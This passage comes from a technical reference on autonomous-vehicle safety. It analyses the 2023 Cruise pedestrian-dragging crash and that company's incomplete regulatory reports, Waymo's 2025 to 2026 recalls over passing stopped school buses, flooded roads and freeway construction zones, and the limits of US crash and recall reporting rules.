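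The woman was crossing against a red signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The impact carried her onto the Nissan and then threw her into the next lane, where the robotaxi was travelling at 18 mph. She landed 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which Exponent calculated was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact, which reduced its speed by half a mile per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but did not calculate how much an extra half second of braking would have softened the impact.

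The software tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided. It checked whether either was likely to enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

The events after the impact were avoidable. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath.

1. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.
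2. Just before the robotaxi hit her, the lidar sensors that its collision software relied on could see only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
3. To locate the impact, the collision software used the latest tracking data, which put her beside the car. It therefore recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.
4. The prescribed response to a frontal collision of this kind was an emergency stop. For a side collision, it was to pull over in the outermost lane.
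5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software did not accept the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward.

The car reached 7.7 mph. Her body resisted its movement, and one rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The software classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car, nearly nine seconds after the first contact. The software had not determined that anyone was underneath, although one of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

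As in Tempe, how the rest of the system responded to a perception error made that error much more harmful. The error that mattered was in the pedestrian's position. Her label made no difference, because the collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle the same way. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But pulling over by mistake after a frontal collision can drag someone, whereas staying put by mistake after a scrape blocks a lane. When the tracking data are poor, the car should therefore stay where it is until a person has looked. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

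### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise had evidence of the dragging in its systems the same night. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. a director posted a message to colleagues about the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had this information before the company met regulators that morning.

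Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video and answer their questions, but not to point out the dragging. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the internet connection failed, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, probably did not see the whole video clearly either. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting. The video played properly only in an afternoon meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. NHTSA received a copy of the video that day, and the DMV ten days later.

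The written reports were worse, because a connection problem can't explain their flaws. A federal order required reports after one, ten and 30 days, describing events before, during and after the crash.

| Report | What it contained about the dragging |
|---|---|
| 1-day, filed 3 October | Nothing. A paralegal who did not know of the dragging wrote the draft, and reviewers changed other wording |
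| 10-day, filed 10 October | Nothing. It stated that there were no updates |
| 30-day, filed 3 November | The car tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary" |

The second report omitted the dragging because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the injured woman in particular. One replied that there was none, but was referring only to her medical condition. Nobody senior reviewed the report before Cruise filed it. Cruise added the dragging to the third report after GM urged it to.

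Cruise did not file California's collision form for automated vehicles, which asks for a narrative. It interpreted the form as applying only to cars with a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit, a later stage of approval.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon paused driverless operation everywhere. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems. In the recall notice, Cruise described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should stay still, for instance after hitting someone low on the ground. According to Cruise, the recall's software update would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision.

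In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* reported that the settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations and meet with the agency every quarter. NHTSA announced that two of the company's reports had left out what happened after the crash. The NHTSA order also records that Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add details about what the driving system had done, so the omissions were not limited to this crash.

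In a criminal case in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the payment was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company keeps to certain terms.

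This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that had not mentioned the Nissan. It was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Its account of who knew what, and when, is more useful than its judgement about intent, and rests on interviews with 88 people and more than 205,000 documents.

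### What companies must report

The federal order that Cruise broke is NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021. In 2023 it covered any crash with injury or property damage if an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian. Companies report minor crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

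Extra time should make first reports more accurate, because engineers will usually have studied the data by then. But more time would not have been enough at Cruise, whose 10-day report repeated the omission.

American manufacturers also have to notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, even if there has been no crash. But the company first decides for itself whether a weakness is a safety defect. If its engineers treat the weakness as something to improve in the next software version, NHTSA may never hear of it.

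European and United Nations rules cover more than crashes. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires manufacturers to report serious collisions promptly and other safety-related occurrences periodically. These include driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when needed. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores the time of events such as takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Manufacturers must also monitor their systems in use and report critical incidents, including potential gaps in safety. The global regulation proposed alongside the UN's 2026 rules for fully driverless systems would add similar duties.

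### Weaknesses that no crash report contains

Under the American order, a company does not have to file a crash report on any of the following if nobody and nothing is hit:

- a car passes close to a pedestrian whom its software never detected;
- a car drives through a stop sign at an empty junction;
- a car enters fog too thick for its ODD and comes out safely;
- a runtime monitor rejects a real pedestrian, and the driver brakes in time.

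The EU regulation would cover the drive through fog if the manufacturer knew about it. The undetected pedestrian is a problem under every set of rules, because a recorder that stores emergency manoeuvres stores nothing if the software does not recognise an emergency.

Tempe could easily have been such a case. If the woman had set out two seconds later, she would still have been in the left lane when the car went by. The software would have changed her label just as often, but it would never have placed her in the car's path. The car would have passed a few feet in front of her at over 40 mph without registering anything unusual.

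Uber's earlier crashes and incidents did not reveal this weakness. The NTSB counted 37 between September 2016 and March 2018 while the cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and a passer-by vandalised it in the other two. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A full loop was 11.2 miles, so these trips covered at most about 560,000 miles. Under the Poisson formula in ISO 21448, driving that far without hitting a pedestrian shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such collisions is below about one per 190,000 miles.

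A crash record and a record of weaknesses need different information.

| | Crash record | Record of the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Date, place, speed, one death, automated driving in use | The software loses an object's movement when its label changes, and does not expect people to cross away from crossings. Affects every route where people do so |
| San Francisco | Date, place, speed, one serious injury, car moved after impact | The software can mistake a frontal collision for a side collision when a person is low on the ground, and then pull over. Affects every car with this software |

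The crash record is useful for counting harm and comparing companies, but an engineer who wants to know where else the same thing could happen needs a record of the underlying weakness. Cruise's recall notice was almost such a record, though the company wrote it a month after the crash.

Regulators also learn of near misses by chance. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two reported by Cruise and two known only from social media posts.

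Before an emergency occurs, developers can search their recorded drives for objects whose labels keep changing, or for people who pass close to the car but whom its planned response never accounts for. Such a search at Uber might have found other pedestrians on the Tempe route whom the software had failed to track.

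## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report under the Standing General Order. The events are still well documented, because Waymo later filed a recall and the school buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras. A year later, federal regulators were still asking whether Waymo's repair had worked.

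Texas law requires drivers on both sides of a road to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or a stop sign, unless the bus is on the far side of a divided highway, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The sign swings out on an arm from the driver's side. Drivers have to wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus, and a passing driver or a car's sensors may not detect them until the last moment.

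### An update that sent waiting cars past the bus

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect to the regulator. The cars already had features to keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that release, an encounter could go as follows.

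1. The car detects the school bus and stops, or begins to.
2. The software calculates that the car may be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It ranks clearing the way above staying put.
4. The car drives past the bus while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

Clearing the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but it is the wrong response to a stopped school bus, whose driver is stopping traffic on purpose.

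This was a failure to meet a requirement, and the input was easy to foresee. The law describes it, school buses run on a timetable, and Waymo had written features for them. The cars had also detected the bus well enough to slow down or stop, so more pictures of buses would not have helped. A monitor for unfamiliar images would probably not have raised an alarm. A separate check that blocked any planned path past a school bus with active signals would have been much more likely to prevent the failure. Waymo's repair changed the ranking in step 3, which suggests that the weakness was partly an insufficiency of specification, in that the design ranked two sensible goals in the wrong order.

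The weakness was also a *regression*, meaning that an update broke something that had worked before. The features for priority vehicles were older than the August release, but Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the new predictions. Engineers who reviewed the release as a change to prediction, and found the predictions more accurate on average, could have approved it in good faith. The failure appeared only in what the whole car did next. (The recall report does not state whether the changed predictor is a neural network, though Waymo's published research on prediction relies on them.)

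Waymo's driving record did not prevent the failures around stopped school buses. Its fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but it had driven those miles with earlier versions of the software.

A test could have caught the problem with fairly little effort, but only if it kept running long enough after the car had stopped for the bus. If the new version drove on in one encounter out of 50, engineers would need to test 149 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). Recorded drives suit this test better than they suit most others, because other traffic has little reason to react to a car that stays where it is. The recording therefore remains realistic until the car moves off, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. Waymo does not explain in its report why its tests before the August release missed the behaviour. A reviewer should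 ask, because the same gap could let another regression through.

### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release, which Waymo deploys broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
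| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events, find the cause and write a repair |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's field monitoring found the 22 September event, which occurred only about a week after the broad deployment, even though it involved no crash and no ticket. Uber's and Cruise's crash records could not contain an event of this kind.

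The committee ordered the hotfix 38 days after the first event, and the last car received it 18 days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on service during this time, although the company knew by 30 October that the problem was serious enough for an unscheduled update.

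Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, from School Transportation News, reports that Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. An assistant chief of the district's police compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

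Neither comparison is fair. The 7,000 passes come from all the human drivers in the area, who together cover far more miles than Waymo does. The 98% are individuals who may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, whereas a robotaxi fleet meets them all day. The police chief has a point about learning, since a ticket may change how a person drives tomorrow, but the fleet keeps making the same mistake until engineers change the software. A more useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Nineteen violations would be 1% of 1,900 encounters but 0.01% of 190,000. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but the answer has not been made public.

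Under ISO 21448, a low average risk is not enough if a known scenario puts particular road users, such as children getting off a bus, at unreasonable risk. A better rate than human drivers therefore would not, by itself, have shown that the risk was acceptable.

### What the bus cameras recorded

NHTSA first learned of the problem from a news report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. In its opening document, NHTSA listed this one incident and no manufacturer reports, but said that earlier similar incidents were very likely given how many miles the fleet drove.

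Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The incident has the same date as the first known event in the recall report, but they may be different events, because NHTSA describes a car that stopped and Waymo describes one that slowed to 5 mph. If the signals were out of view, the Atlanta car also had a perception problem that the ranking of goals does not explain.

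The Atlanta report led Austin's school district to search the video from its own buses. The bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations involving Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. The district mails each ticket to Waymo, the registered owner.

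Waymo reported only 12 citations related to the behaviour to NHTSA, all from between 25 September and 14 November, so its figure leaves out at least seven of the 19 Austin violations. Some tickets may not have reached the people counting them, but some of the violations probably had another cause. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some of the cars did not stop before approaching the bus, and a car that never waits does not fit Waymo's description of the defect well. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and any before the August release must also have had another cause.

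Waymo said its engineers found the defect while studying *increased rates* of cars passing school buses with the stop arm out, which also suggests that some cars were doing so before the August regression. If so, a perfect repair of the regression would have returned the number of violations to its earlier level, not to zero.

### Five violations during the rollout

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. Accounts differ on whether five of the 19 violations happened after that letter or after the rollout ended on 17 November. The later timing would be much worse for Waymo, because every car had the hotfix by then.

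On 20 November, the district's lawyer replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the five violations came after Waymo's letter. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so all five happened before the rollout finished, while some cars still had the old software.

The lawyer concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The five violations support the claim that the updates were too slow, but they don't support the claim that the updates didn't work as intended unless somebody checks which software each car was running. NHTSA has requested the software version at the time of each incident. Waymo's letter was still premature, because a school official who read on 5 November that the company had updated its software would naturally have assumed that the cars outside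 the school had the update.

In one of the five events, a car passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient when it announced the recall on 5 December.

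By then there was stronger evidence that the repair had not worked. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the hotfix, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for almost a minute. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software with the district's buses that month. FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to the 24 the district had confirmed by mid-January. The NTSB mentions one more, on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

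That makes six violations in about five weeks of school after the rollout, excluding holidays. The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 a week, which would have produced seven or eight in the same time. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing six or fewer would still have been more than one in three. The Austin record up to mid-January therefore gives no real sign that the hotfix reduced violations, though a moderate improvement is still possible.

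Waymo emphasised that no collision had occurred and that the cars' ability to detect and avoid pedestrians remained fully functional. Twenty-five passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 11% per pass.

### A remote worker's wrong answer

Waymo's recall report does not mention what caused the violation of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

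Just before 8 a.m., on a clear, dry morning, a bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has five lanes and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the Waymo car behind the bus.) Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

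The stopped Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless cars information or advice. While it waited, a fourth car drove past, this time in the lane beside it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

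In the seven-step process at the beginning of this reference, alerting a human operator is one of the safe responses to a problem. Here the car was already in a safe state when it alerted the remote worker. The worker could not make it any safer, and could only change what it did by letting it go. The monitor in SMIRK was similarly limited, because it could prevent emergency braking but could not trigger it.

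The car should need much stronger evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" sends it past children, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting beside a parked bus until somebody corrects the answer. On 12 January, however, a single "No" from one person was enough.

Suppose that cars refer one bus encounter in ten to a remote worker and that the company tolerates one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. Even if nothing else goes wrong, workers can then give a wrong "No" to only one question in 1,000. If they are right 99% of the time, their mistakes alone will cause ten times the tolerable number of passes. Asking a second worker would help, but less than it seems, because both would see the same view of the bus and could make the same mistake. If most questions are about parked buses, workers will also get used to answering "No".

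The wording of the question made the answer harder to interpret, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could be the answer to either. With separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with what the cameras had detected. A "No" to the first, about a large yellow vehicle with stop arms, should have prompted another look. An answer that is right when the worker gives it may also be wrong five seconds later if the bus driver has just switched on the lights. The NTSB's preliminary account does not cover what the worker saw or how long the worker took to reply. Four human drivers had passed the bus by then, which may have made the scene look like ordinary moving traffic.

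A company could forbid remote workers to release a car that may be facing an active school bus, so that the car waits until its own sensors show that the signals are off. But the car might then sit for a long time beside a bus that had broken down or parked for the day, and remote assistance exists largely to avoid such blockages. A reasonable compromise would be to let one worker keep the car waiting but require two workers, answering separate questions with live video, to release it.

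In its request of 3 December, six weeks before the event, NHTSA first asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and by what criteria the software or a remote worker may decide that the car can proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during an incident and for an account of how Waymo designs changes to the remote workers' interface. Investigators need those records because the car's own log would show only that it had permission to drive.

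The event also shows that hazardous behaviour can continue even when a repair works as its developers intended. Waymo's hotfix stopped cars from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. As far as the NTSB's account shows, the car did wait on 12 January, then left because of the answer it received.

### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week. NHTSA continued its own investigation, then replaced it on 6 November with a *recall query*, in which the agency examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the repair and try to determine what caused the later incidents.

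NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This reply appears in both Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

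NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after the repair does not show that the rate rose. The regression was on the road for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the roughly 36 weeks of school that followed, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two thirds. The real numbers are confidential. The only count visible in NHTSA's summary is eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why this differs from the district's 19.

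If Waymo's reply is accurate, it is good evidence that something improved. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin's cameras alone would have recorded about 30 during the school weeks between the end of March and early November. The absence of citations is very unlikely to be luck, though a change in how the district issues them could explain it.

Together, though, the two statements cast doubt on how much the November repair helped. If there have been no citations since March and citations are a fair guide to incidents, most of the later incidents must have happened in roughly the first four months after the repair. In the invented example, the 25 incidents would then fall within about 15 weeks of school, and the rate would be only a quarter lower than before the repair. Most of the improvement would have come from a later change that the recall report does not describe.

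Citations can miss some passes, however, because a car gets one only if a camera or police officer records the pass and somebody issues the ticket. The first known event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation. To show that the behaviour has stopped, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed, including passes that its own monitoring found.

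NHTSA opens a recall query when it has questions about a recall, so opening one does not mean it has found that the repair failed. It can then close the case or demand a new or wider recall. By early December 2026, NHTSA had published no conclusion, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause for the January event. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

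Waymo responded quite differently to two other weaknesses in the spring of 2026. In both, the road itself had become unsuitable for the cars.

The first involved freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

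A stopped school bus is part of normal city driving, but a closed freeway is outside a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it should drive. The car has to detect that it is about to leave its ODD, even though the same road was inside it an hour earlier. For planned closures, the company can learn of them from the road authority and update the maps before any car gets there. When cones appear without notice, the car must detect them itself.

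The second weakness concerned floods. On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Again, detection worked, but the car's response was too weak.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
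| First event listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First response | Hotfix, from 5 November | Restricted service the same day | Restricted freeway driving after a review that began on 20 April |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Software repair when Waymo filed | In every car | In development | In development |

To address flooding, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the approved scope of operation, and reported this as an interim remedy. In this report's terms, Waymo restricted its operational design domain (ODD) until it could repair the software.

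The freeway case shows that a company can easily lift such a restriction too soon. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. The seven events of 18 May followed. A fleet that runs the same software is likely to fail in clusters like this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service from 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

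The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance can do for a car that has entered a zone. A remote worker is more useful there than at a school bus, because the car is in danger where it is and has to leave. The worker can still give a wrong answer, so Waymo should consider its experience in January when wording the questions it asks remote workers.

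Restricting freeways was probably easier than avoiding school buses. A robotaxi can take other streets if the trip can be slower, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, and avoiding them would have meant closing the service for about a third of each school day. This explains Waymo's reluctance but doesn't fully justify it, because a company could choose a smaller restriction. It could keep its cars off the streets next to schools when lessons begin and end, or require a human decision before any car passes a stopped school bus. The second option would have required more careful remote assistance than Waymo had in January.

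### Recalling software that is already repaired

American recall law developed around parts that customers own. A manufacturer that finds a defect tells NHTSA, writes to the owners and repairs their cars for free. In the school-bus case, Waymo owned every affected vehicle and had finished the repair 23 days before it filed its recall report. It left the recall schedule in the report empty because it had no other owners to notify and no repair appointments to make.

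The delay between repair and recall also raises the question of when Waymo knew that it had a safety defect. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists. Waymo's committee ordered an urgent repair on 30 October, but its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had made a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). An engineer can in good faith regard a hotfix as an improvement and leave its legal classification for later. But if regulators accept that, a company could repair a dangerous weakness without ever disclosing it.

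Filing the recall report after the repair was still useful. The report made public the cause, the dates and the affected software versions, and other developers can learn from them that a change to prediction may interfere with a rule about buses. It also gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check against later events, as NHTSA does in the November query.

In the construction recall, Waymo reversed the order. It restricted the service, filed the recall and then installed the repair. In its first report to NHTSA, Waymo described the remedy in two short sentences and promised an update. It gave the details in the amended report of 2 July. In the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Filing before the repair is installed serves the public better, because the regulator learns of the weakness while the restriction is still in force and can ask what evidence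 will justify lifting it.

The legal definition of a recall also fits software poorly because software changes so often. Waymo's school-bus recall covers versions from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. A car that passed a bus in January was running software outside the recall, even if its behaviour looked the same. Newer software will soon replace the repaired version, and any later release could bring back the old behaviour. Every new version therefore needs to pass a test for that behaviour before Waymo installs it, but Waymo's report does not mention such a test.

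The usual follow-up reports also do not measure whether a repair works. The law requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in its letter about the construction recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). These reports mainly track how many vehicles have had the repair, which is useful when thousands of owners have to bring in their cars. In the school bus recall, all 3,067 vehicles had been repaired before Waymo filed the recall, but they continued to pass stopped buses.
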